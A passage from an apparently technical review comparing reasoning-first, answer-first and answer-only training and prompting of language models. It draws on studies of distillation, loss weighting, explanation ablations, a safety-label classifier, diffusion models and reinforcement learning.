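A smaller check on cardiovascular disease gave a mixed result. Qwen3-8B had a higher ROC-AUC when trained only on answers than when trained to reason first (0.669 against 0.632). But the answer-only model identified only about five of the 171 cases, while the reasoning-first model identified about 21. A developer who needs yes-or-no decisions rather than a ranking could reasonably prefer the reasoning-first model.

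### Model size and the weight of the answer

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders at several model sizes in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5 chat models on five kinds of Chinese language-understanding task, including reading comprehension, topic classification and stance detection, and averaged the results over three seeds. Besides the usual three targets, they tried training the answer and the rationale as separate outputs with separate losses. The table gives the average score over the five tasks. In the answer-only, answer-first and separate-losses columns, the model gave its answer directly.

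| Parameters | Answer-only | Reasoning-first | Answer-first | Separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.39 | 61.25 | 68.09 | 77.03 |
| 7 billion | 88.51 | 80.02 | 84.42 | 88.81 |
| 32 billion | 91.38 | 87.03 | 89.88 | 91.78 |

Answer-first training beat reasoning-first training at every size, but its lead shrank from 6.8 points to 2.9 as the models grew. Answer-only training's lead over reasoning-first training also shrank, from 12.1 points to 4.4. Shi and colleagues conclude that writing the reasoning first does less harm as models grow, and might eventually help. The trend is much weaker when the models are compared by the ratio of their shortfalls from a perfect score. The reasoning-first model's shortfall was about 1.5 times the answer-only model's at 0.5 billion parameters, 1.7 times at 7 billion and 1.5 times at 32 billion. The gap in points may have narrowed mainly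 because all the scores were approaching 100.

Before fine-tuning, the models behaved differently. Reasoning first made practically no difference to the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 1.8 points. Fine-tuning improved direct answers more than it improved answers after reasoning. A developer therefore cannot decide on a training order just by prompting the base model in both orders.

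Unlike in the commonsense comparison, students trained to answer first did worse than those trained on answers alone, probably because the long explanations dominated the plain average loss. Averaging the losses for the answer and the rationale separately gives each part half the weight. Shi and colleagues also trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on separate outputs with the plain average. It scored 70.47, compared with 77.03 for separate losses. That 6.6-point difference is larger than the 5.3 points by which answer-first training fell short of answer-only training.

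Answer-first training with a properly weighted loss might therefore have matched or beaten answer-only training, but Shi and colleagues did not test it. Chen and colleagues gave the answer a weight of 0.35, which serves the same purpose. Wadhwa and colleagues' student models for commonsense tasks apparently did well without such a correction, perhaps because their rationales averaged only 36 tokens. A developer who tries answer-first training should tune the answer's weight.

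The loss cannot explain everything, because reasoning-first training did even worse. At 7 billion parameters, it trailed answer-only training by 2.6 points on the task with the shortest rationales and by 21.1 points on the one with the longest. The tasks also differ in other ways, but longer rationales give a model more chances to go wrong. Annotators read 400 cases that a 7-billion-parameter model got right when it answered directly but wrong after reasoning. Most errors began when the model misread part of the text, not with faulty logic, and the later steps followed consistently from the misreading. Error propagation should produce this pattern in a reading task, but cases selected this way cannot show how common it is.

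These rationales were answer-aware as well, and annotators judged them better for it.

### Which tasks favour which order

The strongest evidence for reasoning first comes from maths. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, compared reasoning-first with answer-only training on 18 tasks, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Their teacher model, GPT-3.5, attempted each training question up to ten times until it reached the right answer, and they discarded rationales that led to wrong answers. Compared with answer-only training, reasoning first raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets and by less on two sets of science exam questions, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks.

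The maths comparison did not include a model trained to answer first. To match reasoning-first training, an answer-first model would have had to beat answer-only training by more than 40 points. The largest such gain in the commonsense comparison was under 16 points, for Phi-1.5 on OpenBookQA, so it seems very unlikely that training on explanations alone would close the gap in maths.

When the model reasoned first, Zhu and colleagues also sampled ten outputs for each question and took the most common answer. A single faulty rationale then has little effect on the final answer, so their result is less informative about a model that writes only one. Still, voting did not prevent losses on most of the other tasks. The losses also persisted with other models, other prompts and, on three datasets, a wide range of learning rates.

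They propose difficulty as the deciding factor, since rationales helped most where answer-only accuracy was low. Their fitted line, with the slope taken as negative to match their plot, is

change in accuracy ≈ 0.673 − 0.803 × answer-only accuracy

By this rule, reasoning first improves accuracy whenever answer-only accuracy is below about 84%. The rule fails for the 0.5-billion-parameter model in the language-understanding study. Its answer-only score of 73.39 should have risen by about eight points with reasoning-first training, but it fell by 12. Reasoning first also did badly on dementia prediction, another hard task.

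A better guide seems to be whether the question breaks down into steps that are each easier than the whole. Arithmetic word problems break down this way, and so do questions that involve tracking objects as people swap them. On a test of such swaps with three options, Ho and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 33.78% after answer-only training, no better than guessing, and 64.44% after reasoning-first training. Judging stance or disease risk requires weighing many clues together. The rationale often just describes the clues, and the model still has to make the same judgement at the end.

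The student must also be able to carry out the steps. On the same kind of swapping problem, Chen and colleagues' GPT2-Large scored 39.11% when it reasoned first and 42.66% when it answered first, both close to guessing. In a revised version of their paper, they too say that reasoning first has an advantage on complex questions.

Answering first does best on tasks where the model picks a label or an option. The medical, commonsense and language-understanding results all support this, as does most recent work with images and video. Liang and colleagues trained two models, each on both orders at once with identical rationales, and used the prompt to choose the order at test time. The task was to decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. After training, both models scored 1.0 to 5.0 points higher on all three labels when they answered first.

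Before training, one of those models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 79.2 on contradictions when it reasoned first and only 52.1 when it answered first. Fine-tuning taught it to recognise contradictions directly, and it then scored one point higher answering first than reasoning first. On questions about pictures that require outside knowledge, the same model did slightly better answering first on the easy questions (88.0% against 86.5%). On the hard questions, of which there were only 70, it got one fewer right when it answered first. Results were mixed on a test of matching similar captions to similar images, for which each model had only 800 training examples.

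*Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also reports better results from putting the answer first, in a 2-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about videos. Training on 900 examples with the rationale before the answer lowered performance and biased the model towards the last option, while putting the rationale after the answer led to strong gains.

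## Why training on explanations placed after the answer helps

On commonsense questions, student models trained to answer first and then explain scored 8.3 points higher on average than those trained on answers alone. They write the explanation after the answer, so it can't change that answer and must help during training.

This benefit is separate from the benefit of avoiding a faulty rationale. Answer-only training makes it possible to estimate both:

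answer-first − reasoning-first = (answer-only − reasoning-first) + (answer-first − answer-only)

The first bracket measures roughly how much a student loses by writing a rationale before it answers, and the second measures what explanations add as training material. On CommonsenseQA, most of the answer-first lead of Chen and colleagues' GPT2-Large student came from not having to write a rationale first. Wadhwa and colleagues' GPT-2 XL student had a lead of 3.7 points, with −4.1 from the first bracket and 7.8 from the second, so the benefit of training on explanations accounts for all of it. The split is approximate, because a reasoning-first student also learns from the explanations.

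As in training with separate prefixes, the answer and the explanation share the same parameters. Leaving out any weights, the answer-first loss is

L = −log P(y | x) − log P(r | x, y)

To predict the explanation r, the model has to use what it has computed about the question x. Training on r therefore changes how the model processes the question, and the answer y depends on that processing. This explains how training on r can affect the answer, but not why it should usually improve it.

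### The error-amplifier account

Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation after the answer works as an "error amplifier", because a student model that answers wrongly then generates an explanation supporting that answer. In one case, the student wrongly answered that Nicole Kidman was not an ideal choice to play Psylocke, with the explanation that the character is male, when she is female. Such an explanation differs greatly from the teacher's. Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss is higher on questions the student gets wrong, so training concentrates on them.

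The training loss of the student model, GPT2-Large, on StrategyQA is evidence for this. When the reasoning came first, the loss was about the same for questions the student got right and questions it got wrong. When the answer came first, the two losses grew further apart as training went on.

The training procedure raises a problem for this account, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. During training, the context contains the correct answer, regardless of what the student would have answered. In the Psylocke example, the student must predict the teacher's explanation after "yes". Its own "no" never enters the context, so it has no wrong answer to justify.

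The account could still be right if P(r | x, y) is lower on questions where P(y | x) is low, even with the correct y in the context. This could happen if the student's internal processing of the question still favours the wrong answer as it predicts the explanation. But Chen and colleagues say the gap widens because the student gradually learns to make its explanation fit its answer. A student that had learned this would use the correct answer to predict the teacher's explanation, which should narrow the gap.

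The loss curves may have a simpler cause. An answer-first student predicts "yes" or "no" from the question alone. If it favours the wrong answer, the correct answer has a probability below one half and a loss above 0.69 (−ln 0.5). A reasoning-first student predicts the answer after reading the teacher's rationale, which usually reveals it, so the loss on the answer is small even for questions the student would get wrong by itself. If the plotted loss includes the answer, the gap would appear only in the answer-first order, even without any amplification. Plotting the loss on the explanation alone would show whether this is the cause.

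Ordinary training already puts more emphasis on hard questions. It raises the correct answer's score in proportion to 1 − P(y | x). This factor is 0.1 when the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and 0.8 when the probability is 0.2. If explanations helped by adding to this emphasis, a developer could get the same gain without them by giving hard questions more weight in answer-only training.

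### Which parts of an explanation matter

Wadhwa and colleagues damaged the training explanations in several ways and checked whether the gain survived. Shuffling the words of each explanation hurt accuracy far more when the model reasoned first than when it answered first. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 XL's accuracy fell from 67.20% to 34.56% with reasoning first, but only from 70.92% to 69.56% with the answer first. Averaged over three students and three datasets, shuffling lowered accuracy by 37.2 points with reasoning first and 1.2 points with the answer first.

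Part of the collapse seems to come from students that never gave a usable answer. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing should score 50%, yet all three reasoning-first students scored below that, and Gemma-2B scored only 20.52%. Wadhwa and colleagues saw a similar problem when they replaced random words with a mask symbol: students that had to write heavily masked text before answering often repeated the symbol until they reached the length limit.

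If the published example is typical, the shuffling destroyed the grammar but not all of the word order. That example is almost exactly the original sentence backwards, which keeps most neighbouring words together.

Masking produced a similar difference between the two orders. With 60% of the words masked, reasoning-first students did worse than answer-only students, while answer-first students still did better. When more words were masked, answer-first students only matched answer-only students.

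Since the explanations averaged 36 tokens, about 15 tokens seemed to be enough. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 15 most influential tokens of each explanation, chosen with integrated gradients. This method scores each token by how strongly a model's output responds as the input changes gradually from a neutral one to the real text. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster, they kept "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". The table gives average accuracy over the same nine combinations of student and dataset.

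| Text after the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (answer-only) | 64.9% |
| Full explanation | 73.2% |
| Full explanation, shuffled | 72.0% |
| 15 key tokens | 74.2% |
| 15 key tokens, shuffled | 73.8% |
| 15 words similar to the answer | 64.8% |

The words in the last row came from Word2Vec, which represents words by the contexts in which they occur. There were as many of them as key tokens, but they gave no benefit, so extra length cannot explain the gain. The Word2Vec words depend only on the answer, whereas the key tokens include words such as "strength" that connect the question to the answer.

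On QuaRel, crowdworkers also marked up to 15 important words in each explanation. Training on those words gave about half the gain of training on the full explanations. The crowdworkers picked only 59% of the tokens that integrated gradients selected, so they may have left out words that help a model but look unimportant to a person.

Another control put meaningless filler tokens before GPT-2's answer. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 filler tokens, then levelled off and eventually fell, and it never exceeded the accuracy from training on real rationales. This control provides little evidence about answer-first training, because filler gives the model extra computation before it answers, which an explanation placed after the answer cannot do.

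### Replacing the reasons in a safety classifier

In October 2026, Alderete and colleagues reported a more direct test, in which all the substitute text came after the answer. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. An 8-billion-parameter model, which had seen the correct labels, wrote a one-sentence reason for each of the 29,095 training prompts. They trained the smaller model with LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

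They then replaced the reasons with other text. The table gives balanced accuracy over 9 to 15 runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on safe prompts and on unsafe ones. The last column shows how often the model flagged harmless prompts that sound harmful. These prompts come from a separate test set.

| Text after the label | Balanced accuracy | Share of the gain | Harmless prompts flagged |
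|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 0% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | none | 58.1% |
| A reason for another prompt, with any label | 80.3% | 42% | 44.3% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 60% | 40.7% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 100% | 29.1% |

Training on a fixed sentence after the answer did not help, even though the sentence was as long as an average reason. The model learned it within a few hundred steps, after which it added almost nothing to the loss. Training on reasons written for other prompts gave part of the gain. The model cannot predict these reasons from the prompt, and their loss stayed near 1.55 until the end of training. The prompt's own reason helped more. Both the continuing loss and the content of the reason therefore seem to matter.

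A lower learning rate for the baseline weakens the first half of that conclusion. When Alderete and colleagues halved the rate for the model trained on labels alone, its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 80.4%, and the gain from training on the prompt's own reason shrank from 4.00 to 2.33 points. Compared with 80.4%, training on reasons from other prompts with any label gives no advantage, and training on reasons from other prompts with the same label adds only 0.7 points. They did not retrain the models with reasons at the lower rate, so the size of the gain with the best rate for each model is unknown.

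The unrelated reasons may have helped mainly by acting like a lower learning rate. The optimiser in this experiment, AdamW, scales its updates to a roughly constant size, so an unpredictable sentence takes up part of each update and leaves less for the label. A fixed sentence takes up almost nothing once the model has learned it, which would explain why it did not help. When Alderete and colleagues trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the gain from the prompt's own reason was only 1.27 points, with a plausible range from about zero to 2.5.

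A smaller caveat is that the runs with substitute text used a later version of the experiment's software than the runs with no reason or the prompt's own reason. A shift of 0.15 to 0.46 points between versions would be enough to change the conclusion about each substitute. The drop in false alarms on harmless prompts, from 66.0% to 29.1%, is much larger, although individual runs also varied a lot on that test.

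Alderete and colleagues state that their substitute reasons do not test the error-amplifier account. A reason written for another prompt should be no harder to predict on prompts the model misjudges than on the rest. Swapping the reasons therefore removes both the relevant content and any amplification, so the advantage of a prompt's own reason could come from either. But any benefit that remains with unrelated reasons cannot come from amplification.

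### Random words as regularisation

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, propose that explanations help partly through regularisation, by discouraging a model from fitting the quirks of its training examples. They trained Mistral 7B to rate how natural, comprehensive and on-topic conversations were, using scores and explanations from larger models and from another version of Mistral 7B. Explanations improved the predicted ratings on all 18 combinations of dataset and rating. The loss on test conversations stayed level with explanations, but often began to rise after one pass over the training data without them.

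In describing the training, Shah and colleagues do not specify whether the rating or the explanation came first, so their study is only indirect evidence about answer-first training. It still includes useful controls that replaced the explanations with several kinds of random text. For ratings of naturalness, the mean squared error averaged over seven test sets was 0.0179 without explanations and 0.0124 with real ones. It was 0.0168 with random dictionary words, 0.0154 with words drawn at random from all the training explanations, and 0.0150 with words from explanations of the same score.

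When Shah and colleagues drew words in proportion to their frequency, the error was slightly higher, at about 0.016. They suggest that common words repeat too often to teach the model much. They don't report how much results varied across runs, so the small differences between these variants may be due to chance.

Dictionary words gave only about a fifth of the benefit. They are harder to predict than words from real explanations, so they should have worked at least as well if a continuing loss were all that mattered. Random text may also do some harm by pushing the model to write nonsense, but this result makes it unlikely that noise alone explains the gain.

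Explanations of 25 to 50 words worked about as well as the full texts. Shah and colleagues note that the explanations tended to open with an overall judgement, so even a shortened one included what mattered. This fits with how well the 15 key tokens worked on commonsense questions.

### Which explanations of the gain survive

The three sets of experiments used different models, tasks and measures, but their results are fairly similar when expressed as the share of the full explanation's benefit that each kind of text kept.

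| Text in the training target | Task | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence every time | Safety labels | none |
| Words similar to the answer | Commonsense questions | none |
| Random dictionary words | Conversation ratings | 20% |
| Text from other examples | Safety labels; conversation ratings | 42%; 45% |
| Text from other examples with the same answer | Safety labels; conversation ratings | 60%; 53% |
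| The example's own words, shuffled | Commonsense questions | 86% |

The best-supported explanation is that the student benefits from vocabulary that links a question to its answer. A student that has to predict "strength" after a question about pitchers learns to associate strength with such questions, which can help it choose the right option. The words do not have to form an argument, which may be why shuffling did so little damage. This also explains why text from other examples kept part of the benefit, since prompts in one safety dataset share many concerns.

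Regularisation probably contributes too, but it is uncertain how much. The best evidence is that training on text from other examples helps. In the safety experiment, a lower learning rate gave about the same improvement without any text.

Amplification of errors may still contribute to the benefit, but the benefit does not seem to depend on it. Shi and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write the answer and the explanation as separate outputs, so it never had to justify an answer it had already given. It still did better than its answer-only counterpart. Giving the answer and the explanation equal weight worked best, which is compatible with a shared-vocabulary account but not required by it.

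The same kind of training also helped on tasks the model had not seen. Shi and colleagues left out one task at a time and trained on the rest. Over four left-out tasks, the 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 35.8 after training on answers alone and 43.9 when it also learned to write explanations. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 73.2 and 74.3. Smaller models apparently benefited more from the explanations, though these results come from single runs and better regularisation could also produce them.

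Measurements inside the models have not settled why this training helps. For questions that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, Wadhwa and colleagues estimated the probability of the right answer at each of the model's 48 layers. After answer-first training, that probability passed 0.6 by layer 32 in 80% of cases, compared with layer 44 after answer-only training. Shah and colleagues found that explanations made Mistral 7B less certain in layers 26 to 31 and usually more certain only in the last layer, 32. They take this as a sign of deliberation, but the GPT-2 XL result suggests an earlier decision.

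All of these ablations used tasks in which the model picks a label, an option or a rating. There is little sign of a similar benefit when the model has to compute its answer. On GSM8K, GPT2-Large did only slightly better after answer-first training than after answer-only training, and it solved few problems either way. Explanations may teach a student that Jesse's carpet question is about area, but the student still has to compute 11 × 15 without writing out the calculation.

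## What is lost when the answer comes first

How much accuracy a student model loses by answering without written working depends largely on how many calculations the answer needs one after another.

### Why some problems need written steps

A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer below. A model with L layers can therefore take a calculation through at most L stages before it writes the first token of its answer, however hard the question is. A longer question gives the model more positions to work on side by side, but no more stages. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack, and the calculation can continue from there. After a rationale of T tokens,

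longest possible chain of stages before the answer = L × (T + 1)

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a 30-token rationale raises its limit from 48 stages to 1,488. The model won't use most of them, because much of a rationale is ordinary wording and a single multiplication may take many layers. But once the model has written 165, it can use that number for every later token without working it out again.

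Suppose Jesse's new carpet costs $7 a square foot and the question is what she will pay. The table shows the work behind each number when the reasoning comes first and when the answer comes first.

| Order | Text already written | Next number | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-first | 11 × 15 = | 165 | One multiplication |
| | 165 − 16 = | 149 | One subtraction |
| | 149 × 7 = | 1,043 | One multiplication |
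| | The answer is $ | 1,043 | Copying |
| Answer-first | The answer is $ | 1,043 | Two multiplications and a subtraction |

Many models write numbers digit by digit from the left, so an answer-first model must write the leading 1 of $1,043 before anything else. If Jesse already had ten more square feet of carpet, the cost would be $973, so even the number of digits depends on all three operations. The model might get close with a rough estimate of 150 square feet, which gives $1,050 and has the correct first two digits. Working with only the last digits would give the final 3. Neither shortcut gives the 4, so a model that relied on them could answer 1,053. If its explanation then arrives at 1,043, a program that has already read the answer will miss the correction.

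Other problems need many calculations but few in sequence, and a model can learn to answer these directly. *OraclePhys* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to read a description of a steel building frame and rank its storeys by how much they would deform under a sideways load. The training answers contained no working. On buildings taller than any in the training set, the model's accuracy at picking the storey that would deform most rose from 25% to 86%. A simple formula for this task divides the force on each storey by a measure of its stiffness, so the model can do the division for every storey in parallel and then compare the results.

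The training answers also had to contain enough information. Training only on the name of the worst storey worked about as well as training on the full ranking (85%), but training on whether the building passed or failed a safety limit taught the model nothing measurable about which storey was worst. Training only on yes-or-no answers is therefore unlikely to teach a model the calculation behind them.

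### Prompts that ask for the answer first

In Wei and colleagues' 2022 prompting test, putting the reasoning after the answer worked no better than leaving it out. If reasoning helped only by drawing on relevant knowledge, it should have helped after the answer too. The result applies to prompting, not to fine-tuning on explanations.

Newer models are much better at arithmetic, but they still lose most of that ability when they have to answer first. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems that each hide three or four numbers in a long passage of filler. The model has to find the numbers and put them into a formula, ranging from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W. Qwen scored 91.8% when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first. On GSM8K, answering first lowered its accuracy by about 67 points, to about 23%. The small students in Chen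 and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments showed no such gap on GSM8K, but they solved few problems in either order.

Telling a model to leave out its reasoning is a poor test of answering directly, because models often reason anyway. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, switched off the separate thinking mode of several models and told them to give the final answer without any reasoning. Qwen3-4B still wrote out its working on practically every GSM8K problem, and its accuracy stayed at 90%. Qwen3-32B left out the reasoning on 93.2% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 44.4%. Accuracy alone would have made the smaller model seem better at answering directly.

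They then made the model answer first by starting each reply for it with "The answer is" and an open box for the answer. The model continued from there, and they scored the first answer it put in the box. The table compares Qwen3-4B's scores in this setup with its scores when it could write freely, averaged over two benchmarks for each question type.

| Type of question | Benchmarks | Free to write first | Forced to answer first |
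|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | BoolQ, StrategyQA | 77% | 77% |
| Multiple choice | MMLU, MMLU-Pro | 65% | 55% |
| Open-ended | GSM8K, MATH | 80% | 19% |

The forced scores come from samples of up to 1,000 questions per benchmark, and most of the free scores come from the full benchmarks. Sampling could shift a score by a few points, but it can't explain a loss of about 61 points on open-ended questions.

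The tie on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence that answering first does no harm. Qwen3-4B answered nearly all of these questions directly even when it was free to write before answering, so both columns mostly measure direct answers. When Lei and colleagues asked it to think step by step, its accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.3% on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, where the model answers a question about a passage it is given.

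Multiple-choice questions are easier to answer without reasoning, partly because the model can compare the options with a rough estimate and partly because it can guess. The loss in accuracy also depends on the subject. On MMLU, where every question has four options, instructing Qwen3-4B to answer without reasoning lowered its accuracy by 9.8 points in science and mathematics but by only 1.8 points in the social sciences.

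Direct answers can also miss a detail that written working would bring out. On one MATH problem that asked for the smallest value, Qwen3-4B correctly answered −9 after some working, but gave 9 when told to answer directly.

A developer may ask for the conclusion first without meaning to. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) investigated an interview-coaching program that gave inconsistent answers when asked whether a user should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash their car. The user has to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. With a short prompt that asked for the situation, task, action and result in turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials. The program's own prompt contained the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions, including one to "lead with specifics". With that prompt, the model answered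 correctly in none of 20 trials for one user profile and six of 20 for another.

In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, recognised that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by telling the user to drive. Jo concludes that the early answer caused the failures. That fits this trial, but the two prompts also differed in length, required style and word limits. In the 20 trials that all failed, no response mentioned that the car had to be there. Either the early answer stopped the model from recognising this later, or the long prompt suppressed the reasoning altogether. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it covers only one question and one large model.

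### Models that can settle the answer late

The models discussed so far write from left to right, so when the answer comes first, they generate it before any reasoning. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. At each step it predicts every remaining blank from the question and the text filled in so far, then keeps the predictions to which it assigns the highest probability. It can therefore place the answer before the reasoning but fill it in afterward.

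Yu and colleagues tested this with LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. On their hidden-number problems, it scored 69.0% with the reasoning first and 57.3% with the answer first, a much smaller drop than Qwen's. When the formula was a simple sum, LLaDA typically settled on an answer at about step 10 of 256. With the hardest formula, it settled on one at about step 203, but got only one of those 109 problems right.

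Settling on answers late explains only part of LLaDA's advantage. When Yu and colleagues made it fill in the blanks strictly from left to right, it settled on even the hardest answers by about step 13, before it had written any reasoning. It still scored 47.2% with the answer first, 18 points more than Qwen. Choosing its own order therefore added about 10 points. One possible cause of the remaining lead is that the blanks after the answer give LLaDA extra positions to calculate in, even before it fills them.

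In Yu and colleagues' test, LLaDA scored about 55% on GSM8K whether it printed the answer before or after its reasoning, but it may have had little accuracy to lose by answering first. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave the same model twice as many blanks and tested it on 247 GSM8K questions. It scored 45.7% when it wrote only the answer and 77.7% when it could also reason. If its answer-only accuracy was similar in Yu and colleagues' test, reasoning added only about 10 points there.

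Training history also seems to matter. Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from a left-to-right model, lost about 46 points on GSM8K when it had to print the answer first.

Yeom and colleagues found that a diffusion model can also settle the answer too early when the reasoning is printed first. They compared letting LLaDA fill in any blank, as usual, with restricting it to blanks within 16 positions of the leftmost one. The table shows accuracy on 1,069 further GSM8K questions.

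| Instruction | Any blank | Only blanks near the leftmost |
|---|---|---|
| End with "The answer is" and the answer | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| The same, plus "Let's think step by step" | 74.3% | 83.2% |

When asked for step-by-step reasoning, LLaDA settled the answer before most of the reasoning in 24.5% of responses, up from 15.9%. The finished text still showed the reasoning first, so a reader could not have noticed. With the shorter instruction, the rule corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers that the model had settled early and 16.4% of the other wrong answers. This suggests that settling early caused many of the errors, but the answers settled early may also have differed in other ways.

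A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions and reserved one blank for the letter of the answer. Without intervention, the models filled it in almost immediately. In one condition, the researchers prevented the models from filling in the answer until about halfway through generation. In another, they instead delayed a word of the reasoning that the model would normally have filled in at about the same time as the answer.

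| Model | No delay | One reasoning word delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying a word of the reasoning, by 2.2 to 13.9 points. With the task otherwise unchanged, an answer is therefore more likely to be right when it follows some of the reasoning. The gain is small for the two LLaDA models, which chose the right option in about 87% of cases without the delay. They might have gained more if they had needed to generate the number instead of choosing from options.

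On MATH-500, the rule that kept LLaDA-8B close to left-to-right order helped more when the model had fewer blanks to fill. It raised accuracy by 8.1 points with 512 blanks but by only 0.4 points with 1,024. With 512 blanks, the model often settled on an answer early and filled most of the remaining blanks with text written around it.

These results are not a reason to switch to a diffusion model if a developer can choose whether the reasoning or the answer comes first. On the hidden-number problems, Qwen scored 91.8% when it reasoned first, while LLaDA scored 74.7% with its best method and order. Diffusion is more attractive when another program requires the answer at the start of the output.

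### Reinforcement learning with and without written thinking

Comparisons based on prompting may exaggerate the loss from answering directly, because developers have usually trained the model to reason first. Reinforcement learning allows a fairer comparison. The model samples several responses to each question, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar responses more likely. A developer can run this training twice, once with written thinking before the answer and once without. The version without thinking usually doesn't explain its answer afterward either, but like an answer-first model, it has to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

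Training without thinking seems to suit small models on visual classification. He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, cite *Think or Not Think* (2025) as finding that it can beat training with thinking, especially in smaller models. They used this method to teach models with 2 and 3 billion parameters to classify plants and animals in photographs. On four-option questions about the most specific category, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 44.4% for plants and from 40.3% to 46.3% for animals. These gains show that training on direct answers works for such tasks, but not that thinking would have done worse. Recognising a species from a picture also involves few steps that a model could usefully write down.

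Theory-of-mind questions, which ask what someone in a story believes, wants or feels, gave the opposite result. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training on OpenToM, a set of questions about short stories. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 46.4% |
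| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 77.4% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without thinking | 60.1% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with thinking | 83.0% | 89.1% |

In reinforcement learning, thinking raised accuracy by 23 points for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. But these gaps are larger than the accuracy lost by answering directly. Models fine-tuned on correct answers, which also wrote no reasoning, came within about 6 points of the models that did. Much of the difference therefore arises because reinforcement learning without thinking taught the models poorly. More than half of the larger model's gap comes from one of the seven question types, about a character's attitude, where training without thinking left accuracy unchanged at 36%.

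The pattern in the remaining 6 points is consistent with the model needing written steps. On questions about what one character believes, the larger model scored 95.0% on average both after fine-tuning on answers and after reinforcement learning with thinking. On questions about what one character believes another believes, it scored 77.3% after fine-tuning on answers and 87.7% after reinforcement learning with thinking. These questions require the model to work out one character's view and then use it to work out another's.

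The comparison between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also depends on their settings. On the structural task, Li and colleagues found that both methods reached 76.0% with the same learning rate and number of training steps, while reinforcement learning at its standard, lower rate reached only 68.7%. Such settings may partly explain differences of a few points between the two methods in Zhong and colleagues' table.

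A dataset with shortcuts can reverse the result. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the training on ExploreToM, a dataset their audit had flagged for shortcuts, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better without thinking than with it (96.1% against 94.3%). But its accuracy on Hi-ToM, a second set of theory-of-mind questions, fell from 43.6% before training to about 34% to 35% after each of the three kinds of training. The models had apparently learned patterns specific to ExploreToM.

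This matters for the fine-tuning comparisons in which answer-first students did best, because many of Chen and colleagues' datasets follow templates and may contain similar shortcuts. Developers can check for shortcuts as Zhong and colleagues did, by changing a few words in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changes. On OpenToM, this change lowered accuracy by 17.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on answers and by 7.9 points for the one trained to think first. The two models also differ in training method, so thinking may not explain the whole difference.

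### Explanations that justify wrong answers

Answering first can affect the explanation as well as the accuracy, and people may use the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer. An answer-first student learns to write explanations that fit the answer it has already given, so it tends to justify its wrong answers too.

In Chen and colleagues' Psylocke example, the student model wrongly answered no, then justified its answer with the false claim that the character is male. A reader who doesn't know the character would have no reason to doubt the answer or the claim. Correcting the claim would not show why the model answered no, because the model gave its answer before making the claim.

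Agreement between an answer and its explanation is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and its explanation supports the answer in 99% of the right cases and 95% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(right | explanation agrees) = (0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.81

Agreement between the explanation and the answer raises the chance that the answer is right by only about one percentage point. If the explanation supported just half of the wrong answers, agreement would raise that chance to 89%, and disagreement would lower it to about 7%. Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning if the model's explanations don't support every answer it gives.

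Models without answer-first training sometimes contradict themselves. When Lei and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B to answer first on open-ended problems, it usually went on to work through them. Their counts imply that in at least 45% of these responses its later answer didn't match the first, although some mismatches may be only differences in notation. Jo's car-wash response is a similar case.

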